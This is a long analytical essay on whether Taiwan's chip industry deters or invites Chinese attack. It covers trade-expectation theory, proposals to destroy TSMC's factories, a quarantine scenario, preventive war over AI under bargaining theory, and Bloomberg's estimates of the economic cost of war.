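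In an opinion article, the Taipei Times (2025) raises a similar objection about the American side. It calls the silicon shield a myth because Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, whereas the island has been a chip power for two decades at most. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, when there was no chip industry to protect. In 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups after Chinese missile tests. Addison read this as partly a warning not to disturb Taiwan's exports, but Washington had a long record of such moves when no such exports were at stake. Chips may still make American intervention more likely, but the shield deserves credit only for that increase.

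### Copeland and expectations of future trade

Dale Copeland, a professor of international relations at the University of Virginia, argues that trade deters war only while leaders expect that trade to last. If they expect to lose access to goods they need, their dependence can push them toward war.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) is a debate about Copeland's book on the subject. In his reply, Copeland explains dependence with an example. Two countries each start with a GDP of 100. Trade raises the second country's GDP to 110, and its economy reorganizes around the goods it can now import. If its partner then cuts off trade, its GDP drops to 85, because it has lost both the gains from trade and its old ability to do without the imports. Its dependence is therefore the full drop of 25 rather than the 10 it gained from trade. It may eventually return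 to 100, but its rivals will have grown in the meantime.

Taiwan's chips deter an attack only if Beijing expects to keep getting them without a war. In the starting case above, waiting is worth 10 to Beijing and attacking is worth 5, after subtracting 20 for lost chips. If Beijing expects Washington to cut off the chips even without a war, waiting also loses 20 and falls to −10. Attacking is still worth 5, so Beijing attacks. If Beijing also thought it could capture the factories and run them, the chips would become a reason to attack.

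Copeland's main historical example is Japan in 1941, which depended on American oil when the United States embargoed it. Tokyo tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions eased and moved definitively toward war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. *When Trade Leads to War*, which Copeland published in August 2022, applies the theory to Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei that month, Beijing fired missiles and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm goods but not chips. Copeland took this as a sign that dependence on Taiwanese chips was still restraining China. He also warned that Chinese officials might decide to take the island if they came to expect a cut-off, and he advised Washington to reassure them that the chips would keep coming.

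Two months later the United States did almost the opposite and restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China has not attacked Taiwan since, which counts against a simple version of the theory, in which losing access to a vital good soon leads to war. A more careful version can still be consistent with this, because China kept buying ordinary Taiwanese chips, built up its own production, and has had some reason to hope that American controls would loosen, as they partly did when Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. Japan in 1941 had no comparable way to replace its oil.

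The evidence for the theory in general is hard to judge. Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and he counts 86.7 percent of the cases as supporting the theory. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that the sample contains only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. It leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896. This sample can show that leaders worried about trade before they fought, but not how often those worries did not lead to conflict. Estimating the risk over Taiwan requires that frequency.

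### Captured factories and the "Broken Nest" threat

China would have trouble running TSMC's factories after an invasion because the most advanced production lines depend on foreign inputs. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists these inputs: lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics and light sources; design software from mostly American companies; and specialty chemicals from Japan. A single missing input could stop production, so an invader cannot get the capability just by taking the territory, as it could with an oil field. Pham and Scholten argue that China would have a stronger reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs.

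Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". According to Pham and Scholten, ASML and TSMC can reportedly switch off the most advanced lithography machines remotely. Even without a remote shutdown, the factories need engineers who know them well, and some of those engineers might leave or deliberately work badly.

It is less certain that the factories would stay useless. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect other countries to impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt that those countries could sustain them, because the damage to everyone would be so great. If they are right, Beijing could hope to restart some production after a few years. That would be a poor reward for a war, but it might have some value to a government that was taking Taiwan for other reasons.

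McKinney and Harris proposed removing this hope in advance. They thought military deterrence was becoming less credible because China might take the island before help arrived. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. (This is one anonymous source, and 14 hours sounds very optimistic for an invasion of that size.) They therefore suggested that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that China would win a "broken nest". At the time, China produced only 6 percent of the chips it used, so losing TSMC would have crippled its high-tech industries during the war.

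McKinney and Harris did not think any single punishment would be enough to deter China. To increase *C* further, they also suggested that Taiwan plan for guerrilla resistance and for missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China, while the United States and its allies prepared sanctions. To increase *W*, they wanted Washington to make clear that it had no plans to support Taiwanese statehood.

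McKinney and Harris acknowledged that the threat to destroy the factories is hard to make believable. Once an invasion had started, destroying them would not stop it, and would ruin the economy that Taiwan was fighting to keep. Taiwan's government might well decide not to go through with it, and Beijing knows this. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm extremely damaging.

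Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines if Nazi Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it could also buy Swedish ore for most of the war, so the case fits Copeland's theory about as well as it fits theirs.

Even a fully credible threat to destroy the factories might add little deterrence. If captured factories would stand idle anyway, destroying them would only deprive China of the chance to restart them later. It could also make American intervention less likely, because the United States would have less reason to fight for factories that Taiwan had already destroyed. McKinney and Harris could accept this, since they wanted to rely less on the threat of an American war. The drawback is much more serious for anyone who thinks the chance of American intervention is what keeps Beijing from attacking.

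By late 2023 the article had been the War College journal's most-downloaded paper for two years, and a reply in the next issue argued that the idea undermined American deterrence, according to Fortune (2023). Another response, The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, pointed out that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips and recommended an embargo on chips for China instead. An embargo has the advantage that governments can offer to lift it if China withdraws.

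Taipei has repeatedly rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants in a war with China. In October 2022 Bloomberg cited an unnamed US official who said that Washington had contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Chen Ming-tong, who headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that such plans were being made, and the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the military's war games did not include evacuating engineers, Taiwan News reported. Chen also said there was no need to destroy the factories, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. In remarks reported by Gizmodo, he said that even if China got the "golden hen", it would lay no golden eggs without foreign parts and equipment.

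Seth Moulton, a US congressman, revived the argument in May 2023 when he said at a conference that Washington should tell China it would "blow up TSMC" if China invaded Taiwan. Chiu answered that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. Moulton had said he was not recommending the idea, but a clip that left this out spread on Chinese social media. Taiwan's premier said the video took Moulton out of context, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster FTV News (2023). The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that such threats would feed Chinese propaganda, and Moulton's remark did so even though it was not official policy.

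The United States could, in principle, destroy the factories without Taipei's consent. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has compared this to Britain sinking the French fleet in 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. Beijing cannot rule out an American strike. But if Washington threatened to bomb the country it is trying to protect, the threat would probably damage relations with Taipei long before it deterred Beijing.

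### Controlling exports without destroying factories

Most of these arguments assume an invasion. A quarantine, in which China's coast guard or navy decides which ships and aircraft may enter or leave Taiwan, would leave the factories standing. In December 2025, Chinese forces rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan's main ports with 14 coast guard vessels and 18 warships.

In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine how China might use such pressure to take over the chip industry. In their scenario, set in 2027, the Chinese military holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. Ships have to stop for inspection on the Chinese side of the strait, insurers warn shippers away, and food and fuel run low. Xi Jinping personally promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Chinese state-backed buyers then bid for 51 percent of TSMC, whose market value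 has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion, and promise to protect traffic to and from the island if Taipei accepts.

A quarantine would get around both channels of the shield. China could let chip shipments through, so it would not have to lose any chips. The United States would be less likely to fight, because it would have to fire the first shot at ships carrying out inspections. A mechanism for blowing up the factories in an invasion would not be triggered.

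Collins and Erickson call the scenario improbable, and several measures could make it harder to carry out. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" in TSMC, which would let it veto a takeover, and US authorities could refuse to recognize a forced sale. Foreign suppliers could also stop serving the company. Collins and Erickson doubt they would hold out for long, because American and allied economies would need the chips whoever owned the factories. American dependence would then give Beijing leverage over Washington. Pham and Scholten are more hopeful, but they agree that supply chains deter an invasion better than they deter lesser Chinese actions. They think foreign suppliers could help deter a quarantine too, if governments said clearly in advance which Chinese actions would trigger retaliation.

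Beijing could use TSMC's exports in negotiations without owning the company. If its inspectors controlled Taiwan's ports, it could let phone chips through and hold back AI chips, then offer to release the AI chips in exchange for looser export controls or a change in American policy on Taiwan. This could bring Taiwan into AI talks without starting a war. It seems more realistic than seizing TSMC because it doesn't require the cooperation of the company's engineers, although Taiwan could respond by refusing to ship anything.

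### The King Cotton comparison

Addison's comparison is with the Gulf War, in which outside powers fought for a supply they needed. Writing in the online magazine Ketagalan Media (2026), Tang Meng Kit compares Taiwan's position with the "King Cotton" strategy of the Confederacy, the Southern states that broke away from the US in 1861. The South grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton. Its leaders restricted exports, expecting that Britain and France would have to intervene to get their supply back, but neither country joined the war.

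Britain and France never intervened to help the Confederacy. Manufacturers had stockpiled cotton, and when it ran short they turned to Egypt and India. The change was slow and expensive, and many mill workers in Lancashire lost their jobs in the "cotton famine." After Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, helping the Confederacy also meant openly siding with slavery, which made it even harder to defend. Tang sees a recent parallel in Russia's attempt to use its natural gas against Europe in 2022, which hurt at first but led European countries to find other suppliers.

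The comparison tests only the second channel, whether need brings outsiders into a war. The two cases also differ in several ways. The Confederacy caused the cotton shortage itself, whereas Taiwan sells its chips freely and China would be to blame for any interruption. Farmers elsewhere could plant more cotton, but other chipmakers would need years to replace what TSMC makes. The United States also has a law and a long-standing policy on Taiwan's defense that are unrelated to chips, while Britain had no such tie to the Confederacy.

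Chips differ from cotton in a way that makes intervention less likely, at least at first. A data center can keep running on the chips it already has after a cut-off, whereas a mill has to close once it uses up its cotton. Washington would therefore have more time to look for alternatives to war than the mill owners of Lancashire had.

Whether other countries would defend Taiwan for its chips also depends on the risks of intervening. Collins and Erickson point out that China, unlike Iraq in 1990, has nuclear weapons and an industrial base that the rest of the world relies on, and that it would be unlikely to let a hostile army gather on its borders for months. Other countries have more reason to intervene for Taiwan's chips than they had for Southern cotton, which was easier to replace, but they would face a far more dangerous opponent than Iraq.

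### Reshoring and the American stake

If dependence makes the United States more likely to fight, making chips in Arizona could weaken the shield. Moulton argued in 2023 that war would become more likely if Beijing concluded that Washington no longer needed Taiwan. Pham and Scholten agree and add that export controls also weaken the shield, by pushing China to become self-sufficient. They base this partly on a longer study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compares international crises and finds that trade in complex supply chains tends to prevent escalation. The study uses semiconductors as an illustration, but no two great powers have yet fought over a leading-edge chip industry, so applying the general finding to Taiwan is a large extrapolation.

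Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, also writing in Ketagalan Media, argues instead that factories abroad give American workers, investors and politicians a stake in a Taiwanese company, and therefore in Taiwan's safety. He notes that the newest technology stays on the island, but accepts that this could change if Washington pushed to close the technology gap. Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, reports the same concern among senior science officials in Taiwan, who want process development to stay there.

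The two sides disagree partly because an American chip factory can either depend on Taiwan's factories or replace them. If it needs parts, engineers or finishing work from the island, a war would shut it down too, so its owners and workers have a reason to want Taiwan defended. They no longer have that reason if the factory can run without Taiwan, no matter how much Taiwanese money went into building it.

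Arizona still mostly relies on Taiwan for AI chips, at least until its own packaging plants open. After that, each new plant would make it a little easier for Washington to separate AI policy from Taiwan's defense, and would also weaken chips as a reason for the United States to fight for Taiwan.

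## What bargaining theory says about a preventive attack on chip supply

Some analysts now think AI could give Beijing a reason to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, although under the silicon shield argument it would not want to lose them. If the United States seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI that runs on Taiwanese chips, China might prefer to cut off the supply, even if that meant war. This would be a preventive attack, one that a government makes because it expects to be weaker later.

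### From shield to target

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, argued early in 2025 that American policy could give China a reason to attack Taiwan. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he says he thinks Beijing has held back partly because its position improves every year. Export controls have made China less dependent on TSMC, so it would lose less in a war, while American AI companies depend on TSMC completely. If the United States then developed AI that mattered militarily and China could not, it would be prudent for Beijing to move "sooner rather than later".

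Thompson put it more bluntly in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in early 2026, writing that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would become "taking TSMC off of the board". China could do this with missiles, without an invasion.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), an article for the national security website Lawfare, argues that cutting off Taiwan's chip supply will do less damage to American AI as plants in Arizona become able to replace Taiwan's. A Chinese government that wanted to do that damage would therefore have a reason to act soon, probably before 2030. The same years include Xi Jinping's 2027 target for his military to be ready to invade, a Communist Party congress late that year, and elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

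Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They see AI as an additional incentive, because one attack could both take the island and slow American AI development.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues more broadly that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Because governments would expect sabotage, they should be discouraged from racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured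 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders might tamper with training data or chip factories. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. The paper says missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep a crisis from getting out of hand, it recommends that governments make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

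*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses Taiwan in a separate chapter, on economic competitiveness. It warns that a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive lead, and it recommends building AI chip factories in the United States. It does not discuss Taiwan's factories as a target under MAIM, but a government looking for ways to slow American AI would surely notice that it could bomb those factories without bombing the United States.

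In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM's threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to strike. The number of targets is less of a problem in Taiwan, where TSMC's most important plants stand on a few sites within easy range of Chinese missiles. But knowing when to strike is even harder there, because losing a factory takes time to affect AI. Beijing would have to attack well before it could tell whether American AI was going to be decisive.

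### Why governments fight over a shift in power

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is that the side gaining power cannot commit itself to the settlement. Once it is stronger, it will have both the ability and the incentive to demand more. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

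In Fearon's model, the declining side may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. For Beijing, that could be a peace in which American AI makes it impossible ever to take Taiwan, even if that AI is not capable of dominating the world.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the shift in power has to be. Suppose war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ in a single step. If both governments care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining side attacks when

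Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the state gains by fighting before the shift instead of after, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for the left side to be larger. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is big enough, since a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

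The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size, because when power shifts slowly, the rising side can make concessions while its rival is still strong. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war as "exceedingly rare", so AI would have to be an exception to lead to such a war.

Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. This fear made Berlin more willing to run risks in a crisis that had started over something else, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself. Fear of American AI could affect a Taiwan crisis in the same way. Such fear does not always lead to war. Hendrycks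 and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Fearon also says that the rising side may want to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, because this can save it from being attacked. When European powers took territory, they used to do something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. The United States could share its strength by selling chips to China, or limit it by accepting restrictions on its own AI.

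### A worked example

Suppose Beijing values what it could get by force now, including the damage to American AI, at 40, and its losses from the war would be 15. Attacking is then worth 25. If it waits and the United States pulls ahead in AI, its position will be worth only 10, so it attacks. Now suppose the two governments agree to limit AI, Beijing fully trusts the agreement, and waiting is worth 30 under it. Beijing then has no reason to attack. The United States might gain from the limit even though it was ahead, because it avoids a war.

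This result depends on Beijing trusting the limit to hold. If Beijing thinks the chance of that is only 50 percent, waiting is worth 20, the average of 30 and 10, and it still attacks. With these numbers, it waits only if it thinks the chance is above 75 percent. The table also shows two changes that remove the motive to attack without any agreement.

| Illustrative case | Gain from force | Cost of war | Value of force | Value of waiting | Beijing's choice |
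| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US pulls ahead, no limit | 40 | 15 | 25 | 10 | Attacks |
| Limit, fully trusted | 40 | 15 | 25 | 30 | Waits |
| Limit, 50% trusted | 40 | 15 | 25 | 20 | Attacks |
| No limit, attack barely slows US AI | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Waits |
| No limit, war is much costlier | 40 | 35 | 5 | 10 | Waits |

By this logic, limits on AI and peace over Taiwan support each other. A limit removes one reason for war, and peace makes the limit easier to keep, because a government that expects a war will want every military advantage AI can give it.

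This supports the shared-interest claim even if China does not need Taiwan's chips. China would get reassurance about American AI, and the United States would get greater safety for Taiwan's chip factories. But linking the two issues would also mean that a collapse of the AI agreement would make Taiwan less safe.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. The gains from breaking such a promise could far exceed any penalty, and a president who meant the promise might have a successor who didn't. American voters might not even mind if their government broke its word to an adversary and came out ahead.

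Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure about several things. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. American promises then only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack, and perhaps only until the rival has caught up. A limit on computing power, checked by inspectors, might be easier to trust than a promise of good behavior, because Beijing would not have to guess what a future president wanted.

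### What destroying the factories would achieve

Destroying Taiwan's factories would only delay the growth of American compute, since data centers would keep the chips they already had. If the United States were a few months from a decisive breakthrough, the attack would come too late to stop it. If the breakthrough were many years away, the attack could cause a longer delay, but China would be going to war based on a forecast, and American companies would have time to build factories elsewhere. An attack would make the most sense at some point between these two cases, but Beijing would have trouble knowing when that was.

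A missile strike on the factories alone would also bring China many of the harms of a war without achieving its main goal, control of Taiwan, and would make the Taiwanese even less willing to join China. Concern about American AI therefore seems more likely to strengthen the case for an invasion or blockade that Beijing was already considering than to cause an attack by itself.

A preventive attack also risks nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so Beijing might gamble that Washington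 would stay out. That gamble would be riskier than usual if the attack was meant to cripple the American AI industry, since Washington could easily see it as an attack on the United States.

Nuclear weapons also make it less dangerous for China to fall behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, points out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to threaten retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon, whose model underlies the preventive-war argument, has argued that countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligence. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the most extreme shift in power that people fear. A smaller American advantage might still be enough to end any Chinese hope of taking Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear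 dominance", in which better drones or cyberweapons let one country subdue others without disabling their nuclear forces.

China may also expect to catch up. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated that Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones, despite the chip shortage. A government that thinks it is only temporarily behind loses much less by waiting than one that expects to stay behind.

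Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk, mainly because of the commitment problem. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) put the probability low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent another country's. If so, an American attack on China's AI projects would be a bigger worry than a Chinese attack on Taiwan's factories.

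The low estimate looks better supported for an attack aimed only at the chip supply. Beijing would run a serious risk of war with a nuclear power to gain a delay, and it could not be sure the delay would be long enough to matter.

### Whether Beijing reasons this way

Thompson and the Lawfare article infer what Beijing might do from its incentives. Neither quotes any Chinese official or strategist who recommends attacking Taiwan to slow American AI.

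Some Chinese evidence supports parts of the argument. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China", and the head of the AI company DeepSeek has called access to advanced chips the company's biggest challenge. Chinese leaders might also treat a breakthrough by an American company as a breakthrough by the American government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

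The argument also requires Chinese leaders to believe that the United States may soon gain a decisive advantage, but the evidence mostly suggests that they do not. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not think such an advantage was near and expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may be betting that talk of human-level AI is hype. All of this evidence is second-hand, from Western analysts who have little access to what Xi and his closest advisers think.

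The institute expects China to follow American AI closely and to have the spies to do it well, so a real American breakthrough could quickly end Chinese skepticism. But Chinese leaders would probably be most convinced of the danger once the Americans had the chips they needed, and by then bombing the factories would do little good.

### Selling chips to China or moving the factories

Thompson wants China to depend on Taiwan's factories again. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei make its own chips at TSMC. He would also tighten the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that its own foundries fell further behind and its companies needed TSMC more. In the worked example, suppose chip sales raise the value of waiting from 10 to 20, because China falls less far behind, and increase China's losses in a war from 15 to 25, because it would lose the chips.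 Force is then worth 15, which is less than the value of waiting, so Beijing waits.

Thompson admits that his plan would "unleash" Chinese AI, and he finds some of his proposals distasteful or even dangerous. He also wants more chip factories in the United States, and until they are ready, he thinks safety requires accepting Chinese dependence on Taiwan.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In a January 2026 interview that Thompson quotes, he compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amodei worries that the chips themselves are a source of power. Fearon and Powell discuss this kind of bargain, usually using territory as the example. A country that gives up a mountain pass makes its rival stronger, and the rival can then demand more. Powell finds that such concessions lead to war only when a single one causes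 a large jump in power. Chips are easier to bargain over than a mountain pass because Washington can sell them in small batches and stop. But it cannot take back chips it has already sold, and China could stockpile them before a war.

A more serious problem for Thompson's plan is that it depends on Beijing expecting the sales to continue, as in Copeland's theory. Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 give Beijing little reason to expect that. Thompson expects Huawei to choose TSMC's better manufacturing if it gets the chance. He is probably right, but Beijing already discourages purchases of Nvidia's chips and might not let Huawei choose.

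The alternative is to keep restricting chip sales and to reshore production, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Once American factories could supply the AI industry, China would gain much less by attacking Taiwan. Until then, restrictions make waiting worse for China while Taiwan's factories remain a tempting target. China's ability to slow American AI is also a kind of power, and reshoring gradually takes it away, so reshoring could create the preventive motive it is supposed to remove. This danger would be greatest if China lost that power quickly. TSMC is still expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad, so the loss is slow, and China is under less pressure to act soon than the Lawfare article suggests.

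Agreements on AI are a third approach. Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while the United States spreads out and protects its own AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve less. Limits on AI itself would go further, because they would address any Chinese fear that waiting would allow an American breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would be "toothless" without verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Washington can loosen export controls in trade talks and subsidize factories by itself, but limits on AI would have to be negotiated in the AI risk talks. If China did fear an American breakthrough, those talks would directly affect Taiwan's security, even if neither government put Taiwan on the agenda.

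## What economic models and war games show

A US–China war over Taiwan could cost the world about a tenth of its economic output in the first year, and both countries would lose heavily. That gives both governments a strong reason to avoid a war, but less reason to talk about AI in particular, because most of the loss in the models comes from phones, cars and disrupted trade. In war games about an invasion or blockade, the teams fought over ships, airfields and electricity, and chips had little visible effect on what they did.

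### Bloomberg's five scenarios

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, described five scenarios for Taiwan over the next five years and estimated how each would affect GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. In the worst case, China invades, the United States intervenes, and the world loses $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of its GDP. That would be a bigger shock than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic.

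The table gives the first-year effects. The likelihood ratings are also Bloomberg's, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

| Scenario | World GDP | China | United States | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War with US intervention | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | Low |
| Air and sea blockade for a year | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | Very low |
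| Higher tensions | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | Medium |
| Status quo | No change | No change | No change | Medium |
| Rapprochement | No figure | Small gain | Small gain | Low |

The ratings are the analysts' judgment, not the model's output. The model takes each scenario as given, so the $10.6 trillion is the cost if a war happens. If the chance of war were 1 percent a year, the expected loss would be about $106 billion a year, still a lot but much easier for a government to ignore.

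Even the friendliest scenario would not guarantee the supply of AI chips. Bloomberg Economics points out that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China gained control of the island's chip industry through unification.

### How a chip shortage becomes lost GDP

The model covers damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling markets. For chips, it starts with Taiwan's share of world production capacity in 2024, which it estimates at 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. It assumes that factories using these chips cut their output by about as much as the chip supply falls, on the reasoning that a carmaker missing one essential chip, a "golden screw", cannot finish the car.

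In the model, a blockade cuts production of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60 percent, and of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In a war, those cuts rise to 75 and 65 percent outside China, because shipping breaks down and China stops exporting its own chips. China keeps those chips for its own factories, so its shortage is only about 30 percent. The model then calculates the effects on suppliers, since a factory that makes fewer cars also buys less steel.

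The war scenario assumes that the United States and China stop all trade with each other, that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and that ports across East Asia lose capacity. In the blockade scenario, the United States and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods, while allies impose 25 percent. The tariffs stand in for every kind of sanction. The war scenario also assumes that market volatility jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That seems mild for a war that would shut down the AI industry's main supplier, and Bloomberg Economics says the real shock could be larger.

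The golden screw assumption could make the estimated loss too high or too low. Companies might have stockpiles or find substitutes, which would reduce the loss. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP.

These figures hardly account for AI. The industry data are from 2022, before most of the AI boom, and the model covers factories that build chips into products but not AI companies that can't expand their data centers. Bloomberg Economics warns that a slump in AI investment could make the American loss larger than it estimates. The model also covers only the first year, and much of the cost of slower AI progress would probably come later.

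### Why the earlier estimates differ

A similar Bloomberg Economics exercise from January 2024, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, or 10.2 percent of world GDP. Since then, the dollar figure has risen while the percentage has fallen, because the world economy has grown. The estimates for a blockade have hardly changed.

China's estimated loss from a war fell from 16.7 percent of GDP in the older version to 11 percent in the newer one, while the American loss stayed almost the same, at 6.7 and then 6.6 percent. The older version used trade data from 2018 and a different trade model, and it counted Chinese, Japanese and South Korean chip output as lost in a war. In the newer one, China keeps its own chip output, which probably explains much of the difference. Since China's estimated loss fell by a third in two years, at least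 partly because of a modeling choice, small differences between countries do not mean much.

*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a much lower figure of "well over two trillion dollars" for a blockade. About $1.6 trillion of this is the yearly revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion is Chinese trade that would suffer because banks stopped financing it. The estimate covers economic activity at risk at the start of a blockade. It leaves out sanctions, fighting and most knock-on effects, which would add to the total.

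Rhodium's $2 trillion figure measures company revenue, not GDP, as the firm itself notes. Revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, so it is larger than the company's own contribution to GDP. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) later misread the $2 trillion as a loss of about 2 percent of world GDP. Rhodium Group's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* estimates that severe sanctions on Chinese banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at risk. These flows are different from both revenue and GDP, and adding them to the other estimates would count some of the same activity twice.

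### How much of the loss comes from chips

For South Korea, The Asia Business Daily splits the 23 percent loss in a war into 15.5 points from chips, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance. This split attributes two-thirds of the loss to chips, but it probably exaggerates how much smaller the loss would be if chips kept flowing, because the model counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock in each industry. For example, if a car industry would lose 65 percent of its output for lack of chips and 40 percent for lack of export markets, the model records a 65 percent loss. With enough chips, the industry would still lose 40 percent, so avoiding the shortage would reduce the loss by only 25 points.

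In a war, China's own export ban would also remove 32 percent of the world's capacity to make older chips, slightly more than the loss of Taiwan would.

The blockade scenario is a better guide to the importance of Taiwan's chips, because the world loses all of them but there is no major fighting and less disruption to other trade. World GDP falls by 5.3 percent, mostly because of the chip shortage. On these assumptions, losing Taiwan's chips accounts for at most about half of the cost of a war, and the war itself accounts for the rest.

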